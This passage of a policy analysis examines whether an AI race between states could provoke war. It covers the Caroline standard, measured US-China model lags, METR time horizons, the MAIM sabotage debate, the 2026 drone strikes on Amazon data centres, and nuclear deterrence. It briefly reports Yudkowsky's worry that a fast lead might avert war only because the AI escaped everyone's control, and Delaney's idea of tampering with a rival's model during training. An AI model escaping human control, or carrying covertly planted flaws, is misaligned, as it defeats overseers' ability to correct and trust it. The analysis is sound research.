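The United Nations Charter forbids the use of force against another state, with an exception for self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take this to mean the attack must already have begun. Others allow a state to act first against an imminent attack, relying on a standard that came out of the *Caroline* incident. In 1837, British forces destroyed the *Caroline*, an American steamer supplying rebels in Canada. Daniel Webster, as American secretary of state, later wrote that the need for self-defence must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means", and that the response must not be excessive.

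A preventive attack fails both tests. After the Osirak raid, the UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel. An attack on an unfinished AI would be illegal for the same reason, unless the attacker could show that its rival was about to use the system against it. The law has not stopped preventive attacks, but it makes them less attractive because the attacker loses allies. It could also give a challenger a reason to call a preventive attack pre-emptive.

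### How well the analogy holds

American intelligence has misjudged several rivals' nuclear programmes, even though these need large, unusual facilities that should in principle be easy to find. It was wrong about the date of the first Soviet test and the material in the first Chinese bomb, and it largely missed Iraq's secret programme. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe contrast the distinctive facilities of nuclear programmes with AI, whose civilian and military uses are closely integrated and often work in the same way. A government deciding whether to attack an AI programme would probably know even less than American intelligence did, because a satellite can photograph a data centre but cannot measure what the AI inside can do.

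An attack also does more harm when civilians use the target. Nobody outside Syria lost much when Israel destroyed the Syrian reactor. The computers that run a leading AI might also run a country's banks and hospitals, and services that the attacker's own companies use. That country's government would find it hard to treat their destruction as a limited raid.

Syria's programme depended on one site, while Iran had three main ones and kept its uranium even after they were attacked. An AI programme could be harder to destroy, because its owner can copy a finished model to another building or country far more easily than Iran can move cylinders of uranium gas. David Albright, a former nuclear inspector, said of Iran that "knowledge can't be bombed, but know-how certainly can be destroyed". He meant that the killing of scientists had made it less certain that Iran could build a working bomb. With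 AI, much of the know-how may be in the model. But a copy is of limited use without enough chips to run it, and whether an attacker could destroy enough of them depends on technical details of the data centres.

Rapid AI progress could make an attack more tempting. A six-month delay is a modest gain from bombing Iran, whose programme is decades old. But if AI were improving fast enough for a six-month lead to be decisive, a challenger that set the leader back six months could catch up. Governments would also have less time to think. American officials discussed China's bomb for almost two years, and the case for restraint got stronger as they studied it.

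The most important difference is that the likely leaders and challengers in AI already have nuclear weapons, while Iraq, Syria and Iran did not. The statistical work by Fuhrmann and Kreps covers only attacks on states without them. Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that a nuclear-armed state can answer any serious enough threat by raising the risk of nuclear war or using a few of its weapons. That does not protect it from every attack. Fearon mentions that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia in 2025 and struck airfields there. The airfields held nuclear-capable bombers, and Russia did not respond with a nuclear attack. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival, so it had less to lose than a country at peace.

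The successful raids are therefore a better guide to what a leader might do to a small challenger without nuclear weapons than to a war between the United States and China. The decisions of 1945 to 1969 are closer to that case, and none of them led to an attack. But the Americans who decided to tolerate China's bomb had concluded that it would change little. A challenger that expected to lose its independence to the leader's AI could find little reason in this history to wait.

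## Measurements of how long an AI lead lasts

How long a challenger could safely wait depends on the catch-up window. The window closes when a challenger builds, copies or steals a system as good as the leader's, or when the leader gains complete control.

Nobody has measured how long a state would take to gain complete control, because nobody knows what it would have to do with its AI to get it. But several organisations have measured how quickly Chinese developers match American models, which is some guide to how long a monopoly might last. These measurements may underestimate how long it would last, since American companies sell access to their models and a state with an AI singleton probably would not.

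### How far behind China is

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks how far the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed ones at cyberattacks. In July 2026 it put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October, did about as well on three simulated computer networks as a model that Anthropic had released in June. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concludes that the lag has broadly held.

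Other estimates are similar. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives a lag of four months, based on a report by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the lag could reach nine months because of American export controls on chips and a crackdown on distillation (training a model on a rival's outputs).

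Some widely reported figures look much smaller because they compare test scores rather than dates. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models were 6 per cent behind in June, after averaging 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. The state-owned newspaper China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts the gap at about 3 per cent in October.

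The size of a gap in scores depends heavily on the test. In July, British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. A government worried about cyberwar would learn more from that result than from a 6 per cent gap across general tests. For estimating the catch-up window, the lag in months is more useful than a gap in scores.

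### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that progress looks clearly faster once those are counted. He also quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who says the companies run their AI with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as members of the public do.

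The true lag could be longer than the published one. If an American company used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and a Chinese company matched it five months after the release, China would be eight months behind. Chinese companies may hold models back too, which would bring the true lag closer to the published one. A challenger would know about its own unreleased models but would have to guess at the leader's, so it could easily think it had more time than it did.

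### What a six-month lead amounts to

The same lag matters more when AI is improving faster. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizons of public models were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours.

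If a challenger follows the same path some months behind the leader, the leader's horizon is longer by a factor of 2 to the power of the lag divided by the doubling time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a steady six-month lead makes the leader's horizon about 3.2 times as long as the challenger's. If progress became twice as fast, so that horizons doubled every 1.8 months, the same lead would make it about 10 times as long.

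| Lag | Gap if horizons double every 3.6 months | Gap if they double every 1.8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2.2 times | 4.7 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 9 months | 5.7 times | 32 times |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version. With that range, a leader six months ahead would have a time horizon between 2.9 and 3.6 times the challenger's. The horizons are less certain, and one plausible kind of error could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But an error that affected both horizons equally would leave the ratio between them unchanged.

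In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), the statistician William Fithian reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He found that raising an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The significance of a tenfold gap between two states would therefore depend on the stage of the race.

Neither 3.2 nor 10 measures military power. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are self-contained, can be checked by a computer, and come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Models do worse on messier work, and war is extremely messy, partly because the enemy tries to make it so. A horizon is also the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, and a 50% success rate is a poor standard for an attack meant to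 disarm a nuclear power.

The leader's AI might design a better missile, but somebody would still have to build, test and deploy thousands of them. The leader's advantage might also hardly matter on tasks well within the weaker model's horizon. If the leader's horizon is 27 hours and the challenger's is about 8, both can probably do most tasks that take an expert an hour. These horizon measurements are more relevant to cyberattacks than to other kinds of fighting, but even there the result depends on the target's defenses.

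### Whether AI research will widen the lead

A small lead could grow if the leader's AI speeds up the leader's own research. Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI suggest that this speed-up has begun. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March.

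Outside evidence supports this. According to Mowshowitz's summary, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and found that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably responsible for most of the increase, and METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. But readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

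METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small experiment, comes closer to comparing a leader with a challenger. It randomly assigned people to an older or a newer Anthropic model and gave them eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster. Those with the newer model needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This was a pilot with one task, and research as a whole would speed up by less, because experiments take time to run however quickly people write the code.

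There is also good evidence that AI-led research is further off than these figures suggest. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google found when their own staff used AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, the task length implied by the chart was 33 times what OpenAI found and 41 times what Google found. Judgement seems to be a particular weakness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful.

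Even a real acceleration lengthens the lead only if the challenger doesn't get it too. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and its research doubles in speed. If the challenger's research also doubles in speed six months later, it will still be six months behind, though each month will bring twice as much progress as before. If the challenger stays at the old speed, the leader will make two years of progress in the next year while the challenger makes one. The challenger will then need another 18 months to reach the point the leader had reached by the end of that year.

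### Chips, copying and theft

So far, China, the challenger, has kept getting much of what the United States, the leader, gets. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide China's AI capabilities into those it produces from its own chips, talent and data, and those it gets from the United States. The American share includes smuggled chips, espionage, returning researchers and the help Chinese engineers get from American models. They think distillation deserves particular attention because it may matter a great deal and may be possible to stop.

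A leader could make distillation much harder by keeping its best model to itself, because a rival cannot collect the outputs of a model it cannot use. The recent lag of four to seven months comes from a period when companies released most of their models, so it probably understates how long a state could keep a monopoly on a system it ran in secret.

Theft could end such a monopoly suddenly, because a spy who copied the model's weights would give the challenger the finished system, as happens in the forecasters' scenario. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites other writers who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. Anthropic's redactions, which the company said were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", support the idea that knowledge alone is valuable.

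A state that steals a model still needs chips to run it. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) estimated that the United States had about 75 per cent of the computing power in a dataset of 500 AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. A thief with a fifth of the leader's computing power could put only a fifth as many copies of the same AI to work. Research with AI is also expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, or about $600,000 over a working year. A lead in computing power is therefore likely to last longer than a lead in any particular model or idea. It isn't entirely secure, because a war in Taiwan could cut off a large share of the world's advanced chips.

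### If the leader waits

The leader might also choose to shorten its lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation that would make American companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

If a 90-day wait stopped the leader's progress while the challenger kept going at full speed, a six-month lead would fall to three months. At METR's doubling time, the ratio of the leader's time horizon to the challenger's would fall from 3.2 to 1.8. A second 90-day wait would eliminate the rest of the lead.

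The real loss would probably be smaller. Under Amodei's proposal, researchers could keep working with their older models. The challenger might also slow down, so tilmanr and Schaeffer think the important question is how large the gap would be if American companies slowed down, not how large it is today. If half of China's progress depended on new American models, a three-month wait might shorten the American lead by only a month and a half. But China could still spend the wait learning from American models that had already been released.

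A shorter lead makes the challenger less afraid of being shut out, but it gives the leader more reason to fear losing its monopoly. In the bargaining models, suddenly losing the monopoly can make the leader attack. A wait before anyone has a singleton carries less of this risk, because the leader has no monopoly to defend yet.

### Whether speed makes war less likely

Writers disagree about whether gaining a lead quickly would prevent a war or hasten it. The Metasophist's *AI and the Probability of Conflict*, an essay that treats AGI as obedient to its owner, argues that a very fast advance would probably make war less likely, because by the time the challenger understood its position, it would be too weak to attack. The essay also notes that a fast advance in secret would leave one side knowing much more than the other, so governments could easily miscalculate.

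The argument is weaker if the challenger has nuclear weapons. The same essay says that a dominant state could not safely attack a challenger that was about to get AGI, because the challenger might retaliate with nuclear weapons. But the challenger would still have those weapons if the dominant state got AGI first, so it would be helpless only if the dominant state's AI could disarm it very quickly.

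Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, raised a different objection in a comment on The Metasophist's essay. He expects an AI that is safe at low power to become less safe as its owners increase its power, and thinks an arms race would push them to keep accepting a little more risk. A fast lead might then prevent a war between states only because the AI had escaped everyone's control.

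Rendall and colleagues doubt that a challenger's government would normally attack earlier. Its leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and the paper finds it hard to imagine China or the United States starting a war with a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues think a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

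Both views can be right because they concern different moments. Suppose a challenger needs three months to notice a threat, agree on a response and prepare an attack. If the window lasts six months, it can watch the leader's working system for three months before deciding. If the window lasts one month, it has to start at least two months before the system works, when all it has is a forecast. A fast advance therefore leaves no time for a war if it surprises the challenger, but gives the challenger a reason to attack on weak evidence if it is expected.

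A complete surprise looks unlikely at present, because American companies publish how much of their research AI does and METR publishes how fast AI is improving. A challenger would probably expect a fast advance without knowing when it would come, which is more dangerous than a complete surprise. Many governments would still refuse to risk a nuclear war over a forecast. If the window for attack were as long as the lags measured in 2026, four to seven months, a challenger could wait until the leader's system was working and still act in time.

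## Technical assessments of attacks on an AI programme

Even a timely attack would help a challenger only if it did enough damage. No government has openly attacked a rival's AI programme to keep it from getting ahead, so analysts have had to work out what such an attack would need to hit and how soon the victim could recover. Since 2025, much of the debate has been about Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

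### The case that sabotage would work

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed MAIM. It argued that a rival's superintelligence would threaten a state's survival whether or not the rival could control it. According to the paper, states would therefore cripple any rival project that came close to superintelligence, and a government that expected this would not try to build it.

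In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) think sabotage is relatively easy because of the way companies build AI today. A leading model needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to put underground easily. Most AI companies guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could delay supplies of the best chips for months or years. A developer could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money it needs to compete.

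A state would escalate its attacks in steps, starting with espionage, then secret interference with a rival's training runs, then open cyberattacks and physical attacks on data centres. It could then widen the hostilities to targets that have nothing to do with AI. Each step gives the rival a chance to back down. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, adds that an attacker may not know whether the milder methods work until it has tried them.

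The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after suffering a first strike. But a state practising MAIM would attack before its rival's project finished, rather than in retaliation, so it would not need forces that could survive a first strike. The threat could work even if the victim never learned who had attacked it.

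To keep mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) stable, Hendrycks and his colleagues want governments to discuss what would provoke them, escalate gradually, and let one another verify what their data centres are doing. They also want states to avoid protecting their AI so heavily that rivals suspect them of seeking dominance. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, writes that a supporter of MAIM might build data centres in remote places, so that sabotage would kill fewer people, and forgo the strictest cybersecurity, so that rivals could see what it was doing. A government that thinks it is winning may be reluctant to accept these measures.

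### Seeing how far a rival has got

A rival's progress towards superintelligence may be harder to detect than incoming nuclear missiles. Wildeford and Delaney warn in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that developers may learn to spread training over many sites or hide it. Even if a project were not hidden, its rivals might not be able to judge how dangerous it was. Abecassis observes that AI companies cannot reliably predict how well their own next model will find flaws in software, and that they can keep improving a model after its training ends. A foreign government would have to make the same prediction using only what its spies had learned.

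Abecassis also finds the original proposal circular. Under the proposal, the threat of sabotage would give a state the leverage to demand inspections from a rival. But the state would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. It could avoid this problem by threatening something else the rival valued, but that would be blackmail, and the rival might refuse.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on foreign AI companies. They also argue that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. This is true, but it only partly defends MAIM, because bad information does more damage to a policy of attacking at the right moment than to a policy of not attacking.

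Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely, since American companies are unlikely to keep its spies out. But predicting what an unprecedented technology will do is much harder than tracking its development. A spy can report how many chips a company has and how its models score on tests. The challenger most needs to know whether those models could defeat it, and perhaps nobody inside the company knows that. Influential people in China are also more likely than those in the United States to doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence.

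### Where to draw the line

Even a challenger that could see everything would have to decide when to act. AI progress comes in small steps, and no single step seems to justify a war. Hendrycks suggests setting the threshold at what he and his colleagues call an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems design the next generation without human help.

According to Anthropic, its model led about a quarter of the company's research in August 2026. If that share kept rising, to 60 per cent and then 80, there would be no clear threshold at which to attack.

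Abecassis objects that this line comes too late. A recursion is the last stage before superintelligence, so a state that waits for it has almost no margin for error, and some people think the process could run too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that it would take months to years in most projections. They add that inspections could let states agree on earlier lines.

They also doubt that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out how destructive it would have to be. Delaney makes the same point about Russian aircraft in NATO airspace. Nobody has told Russia exactly what would get one shot down, but Russia is more careful than it would be if it knew NATO would never shoot.

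These examples are weaker than they look. Both governments know that something has happened when a cyberattack blacks out a city, but a state leading in AI might cross a vague line in research while believing it was still well short of that line. Abecassis would move the line much further back, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, both of which inspectors could see. The proposal would mean giving up some of the benefits of advanced AI for a time, and it comes close to the international halt that Barnett and Scher, also at MIRI, recommend.

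### Copies and repairs

Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so after an attack they can resume training from the last good copy, at a different site if necessary. Wildeford and Delaney therefore doubt that an attack would end a determined programme.

A MAIM co-author replied in the comments under their article that copying can also help the challenger. The gap between the two countries threatens the challenger, and stealing the model narrows that gap without breaking anything. Since any surviving copy needs chips to run on, the outcome depends on how much hardware an attacker could destroy or disable, and for how long.

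Abecassis expects sabotage to achieve less than an attacker would hope. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges within its reach. Attacking all of a leader's AI chips would be harder still because they are of different types and belong to different companies, and operators could limit the damage by turning off the power. If sabotage slowed the leader by a fifth while the challenger continued at full speed, the challenger would need two and a half years to make up a six-month lead. A single attack that stopped the leader completely for six months would close the same gap in those six months. Delaney uses a six-month delay as the test of successful sabotage, which is about the length of the American lead in 2026.

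A threat of delay may also fail to deter. The RAND researchers Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025) that a government that gives up its programme loses much the same thing as one whose programme is sabotaged, so a threatened government might as well go ahead.

An example with invented numbers shows how reliable the sabotage would have to be. Suppose that superintelligence is worth 100 to the leader, a ruined project is worth −10, and giving up is worth 0. The leader will race unless it thinks sabotage has more than about a 91 per cent chance of succeeding. If the challenger can also punish the leader, so that failure is worth −100, that threshold falls to 50 per cent. Abecassis likewise concludes, without using numbers, that if sabotage can only delay a project, the threat has to rest on punishment, which is much more likely to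 start a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM might not stop a government that was willing to race whatever the risk. They think it would still make that government spend heavily on protection and steer it away from the riskiest methods. If the government ignored every warning, they argue, its rivals would at least know that it was willing to take such risks, and could justifiably consider "sober next steps".

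### The risk of a wider war

A nuclear power can retaliate against sabotage with much greater force. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on American soil would be even more dangerous. China's leaders might reasonably choose to risk American domination rather than nuclear war, and if American leaders expected that choice, the threat of sabotage would not deter them.

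The RAND researchers doubt that either country could carry out the larger version of the threat. Mazarr recalls them arguing that neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Each side would be watching the other for signs of a breakthrough with "an intensity verging on paranoia", and could easily start a war by mistake.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to the critics that a state that tries to gain total dominance is the aggressor, and that sabotage is self-defence. They expect other governments to come round to this view, much as governments came to accept a nuclear balance that would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also warn that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting the leader's programme or stealing its models.

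States would certainly fear a rival's superintelligence even without MAIM. But the two sides of this debate are partly discussing different attacks. The lower steps of MAIM are believable because states already interfere with one another's computers, and this has rarely led to open fighting. These steps would also do the least to stop a programme, while the attacks that might set a leader back could start a war.

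Delaney estimates the probability that MAIM describes what will happen, using his own judgement for all three inputs. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that China would delay the American programme by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 per cent for MAIM. The same figures give a 42 per cent chance of serious sabotage and a 17 per cent chance that the United States would refuse to back down afterwards. The 17 per cent is not a forecast of war, since the United States might just rebuild.

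China might also not want to attack. Karl Mueller of RAND, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that it could let American companies do the pioneering work and then put the results to better use. Attacking American laboratories would then destroy research that China hoped to copy. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders might doubt whether the US government could control a private company's AGI.

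### What drones did to Amazon's data centres

Iranian drone attacks on 1 March 2026 provided some direct evidence of how data centres fare in a war. Drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another came down near a third in Bahrain. Tuoi Tre News called the Emirates attack the first military action to disrupt a major American technology company's data centre. Iran was retaliating for the American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, the day before.

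Amazon divides its computing in the Emirates into three zones so that a fault in one will not bring down the others. Iranian drone strikes knocked out two of the three, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Iran confirmed that it had targeted Amazon's cloud. Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the outages affected banking and payments. Amazon told customers to expect a "prolonged" recovery because of the physical damage, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026).

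The drone in Bahrain damaged Amazon's infrastructure by landing close to the building, and Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying that the strikes had disrupted its power supply. The largest AI data centres need as much electricity as a city, and Mueller counts power stations and transmission lines among the likely targets of an attack on an AI programme. Disabling them might be easier than destroying the chips, but it would also black out homes and hospitals.

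Later that month, drones disrupted Amazon's Bahrain site again. The Free Press Journal reported that Amazon was helping customers move their work to other regions while it recovered. The attacks supported both sides of the argument about MAIM, because the buildings were easy to damage but at least some of the work moved elsewhere.

These were commercial sites within easy reach of Iran, in a war that had already begun, and nothing suggests that Iran was trying to slow down anyone's AI research. A challenger trying to slow American research would have to strike across an ocean, and the American government could not be sure that an approaching long-range missile carried a conventional warhead. The challenger would also face a great many targets. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) forecasts that the biggest American technology companies will spend some $670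 billion on computing sites in 2026, about 2 per cent of the country's economic output. Not all of that goes into training the most advanced models, so fewer sites are critical, but a damaged programme could move to any of the large sites built this year.

### Taiwan

The chip supply is more concentrated than the data centres. TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and most of its factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A blockade or an invasion could cut the leader off from new chips without a missile strike on the United States. China would lose less than the United States because American export controls already limit which chips China can buy.

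Losing Taiwan's chip factories would take effect slowly, because chips already in data centres would go on working for years. By Pilz and colleagues' estimate, the United States would still have a five-to-one advantage in computing power on the day the factories closed. The loss would matter a great deal in a race with years to run, but hardly at all if the leader were a few months from completing its control.

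China and the United States might also go to war over Taiwan for reasons unrelated to AI, and Mueller notes that either might then attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or to force concessions. Delaney thinks such attacks would seem much less outlandish once fighting had begun. A challenger would no longer have to justify firing the first shot at a nuclear power, and a data centre would be one more military target. A challenger that feared the leader's AI might therefore readily let a crisis over Taiwan grow, although it would be risking the same nuclear war that made a direct attack unattractive.

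### Once the leader's system works

MAIM is a plan for stopping an unfinished project, and a leader with a working AI singleton would be a harder target. Mazarr and his colleagues argue that whichever side reached superintelligence before the other attacked could prevent the attack. If they are right, the challenger's best opportunity to attack would have passed before the catch-up window opened.

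That probably overstates how quickly the leader could protect itself. Fearon, also in Kreps and colleagues' collection, points out that a military idea requires engineering, production and training before it can be used. A new system might find and remove foreign intruders from the leader's networks quite soon, since Fearon expects any great advance in cyberattack to bring a similar advance in defence. But moving the data centres, or building thousands of interceptors to defend them, would take longer.

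Theft and quiet sabotage would therefore fail first, while missiles might still get through for months or years. A challenger that had been counting on the milder options could be left with only the most dangerous ones just when it was most frightened.

The challenger would also have more to destroy than the leader would. A training run depends on one site or a few, but the leader could run copies of a finished model in many ordinary data centres. The challenger would have to shut down enough computing power that the system was no longer decisive. If the leader had five times as much computing power as the challenger, the challenger would have to destroy four-fifths of it to make the two equal.

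The leader could strike back at the challenger's own programme, which would be smaller and probably less well defended against a superior AI. If the challenger attacked and failed, it could therefore lose its last chance of catching up. The leader might also attack first. MAIM depends on each side being able to cripple the other, but during the catch-up window perhaps only the leader could do so.

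One kind of sabotage could still work late if the challenger had prepared it early. Delaney suggests that China might tamper with an American model during training, or claim to have done so. American commanders would then have trouble trusting the system in a war, even if nothing was wrong with it. The claim would be very easy to make, but the leading state might dismiss it as a bluff.

This gives a challenger that believes in MAIM a reason to act before the leader's system works, unless it expects its missiles to remain effective for some time afterwards.

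### Resilience instead of threats

Two proposals from RAND researchers start from the opposite idea, that states would be safer if no state could cripple another's AI. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter whatever new weapons a rival's AI produces. The United States would prepare to withstand the arrival of AGI, whoever builds it first, rather than try to win the race or slow it down.

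According to the *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous and rather critical review, the strategy would involve strengthening and dispersing data centres, protecting key people, and creating two new agencies, one to watch foreign AI and one to organise quick responses. The reviewer notes that the strategy faults MAIM for assuming that states can tell when a rival is close to AGI, yet relies on American intelligence to spot dangerous uses of AI in time. The two tasks differ somewhat, because a new weapon has to go through testing and production, which spies can watch, whereas a model may become more capable without any outward sign.

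Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, adds a formal commitment by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI programmes. Both would improve their intelligence gathering, protect their data centres and the rest of society, and keep investing so as not to fall far behind. Mazarr argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards, because nuclear peace lasted through neither side being able to gain by striking first, and MAIM would make striking first the rule.

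| | MAIM | AGI Rideout | Resilient Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is meant to prevent war | Fear of sabotage | Confidence that the country can absorb and counter a rival's advance | Pledges not to attack, and the ability to survive an attack and retaliate |
| Treatment of data centres | Keep them open to attack | Make them harder to destroy | Hide, disperse and defend them |
| Pace of AI progress | Slow down near the danger line | Prepare for any pace | Stay roughly level with the rival |
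| Main way it could fail | Nobody sees the danger in time | Countermeasures come too late | One side pulls far ahead suddenly |

Mazarr's case depends on superintelligence arriving gradually, and in some fields long before others, so that there is no single moment when anyone could dominate. Most of the evidence so far fits this, including the lag of a few months between American and Chinese models, but the recent acceleration of AI research is a reason for doubt. The anonymous reviewer raises the same problem for the Rideout strategy, arguing that if AI improved itself fast enough, a country that rode out the transition might only be postponing its defeat.

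Hendrycks and Khoja fear that heavily protected and secretive projects would cause panic. They may well be right about a leader close to completing its control, because the protection would take away the challenger's last means of resistance. The same measures would calm tensions if the challenger took them, because a country that expects to survive the leader's AI has less reason to attack it. A leader that wanted to avoid war might therefore have to let the challenger protect itself too, which would leave the leader less able to stop it from catching up.

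## Technical assessments of AI against nuclear deterrents

A leader that let its challengers protect themselves would have to decide whether that included their nuclear weapons. A state has a second-strike capability if enough of its nuclear forces could survive an attack to devastate the attacker in return. No government has attacked a major nuclear power to destroy this capability, although the United States has long kept its rivals' nuclear forces under threat. If an AI singleton made such an attack likely to succeed, the leader would have a decisive strategic advantage over challengers with little else to stop it.

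### What depends on the answer

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that whether challengers keep a second-strike capability matters more than which country builds AGI first. If they keep it, the leader cannot dictate terms to them, and both sides have less reason to strike. A challenger that can still destroy the leader's cities does not need to attack the leader's AI to survive, and the leader would suffer severe damage in a war however strong it becomes.

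North Korea shows how much protection a small nuclear force can give. Its population is 7 per cent of America's and its economy is tiny, yet Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, considers it quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads but could not make North Korea give up its arsenal. A leading state whose AI had multiplied the size of its economy might have the same trouble getting China to give up its weapons.

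Nuclear weapons do not deter everything. Goldstein and Salib doubt that the United States could credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A state that leads in AI might therefore win many wars in other countries without attacking its nuclear rivals' territory.

### The claim that AI could disarm a nuclear power

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence would probably be enough to overcome a nuclear deterrent. In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), part of the essay series *Situational Awareness*, he draws on the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He expects a billion automated scientists to open a similar gap very quickly, so that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would be just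 as decisive. If AI improved explosively, a lead of a few months might be enough.

He imagines countering nuclear forces with sensors that can find the quietest submarines and with robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Millions or billions of drones the size of mice could cross the border unseen and sabotage the weapons. He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow the work.

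The Gulf War supports only part of this argument, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. An army can win without destroying every enemy tank, but if an attacker destroyed 99 per cent of an arsenal of 1,000 warheads, the remaining ten could still destroy ten of its cities.

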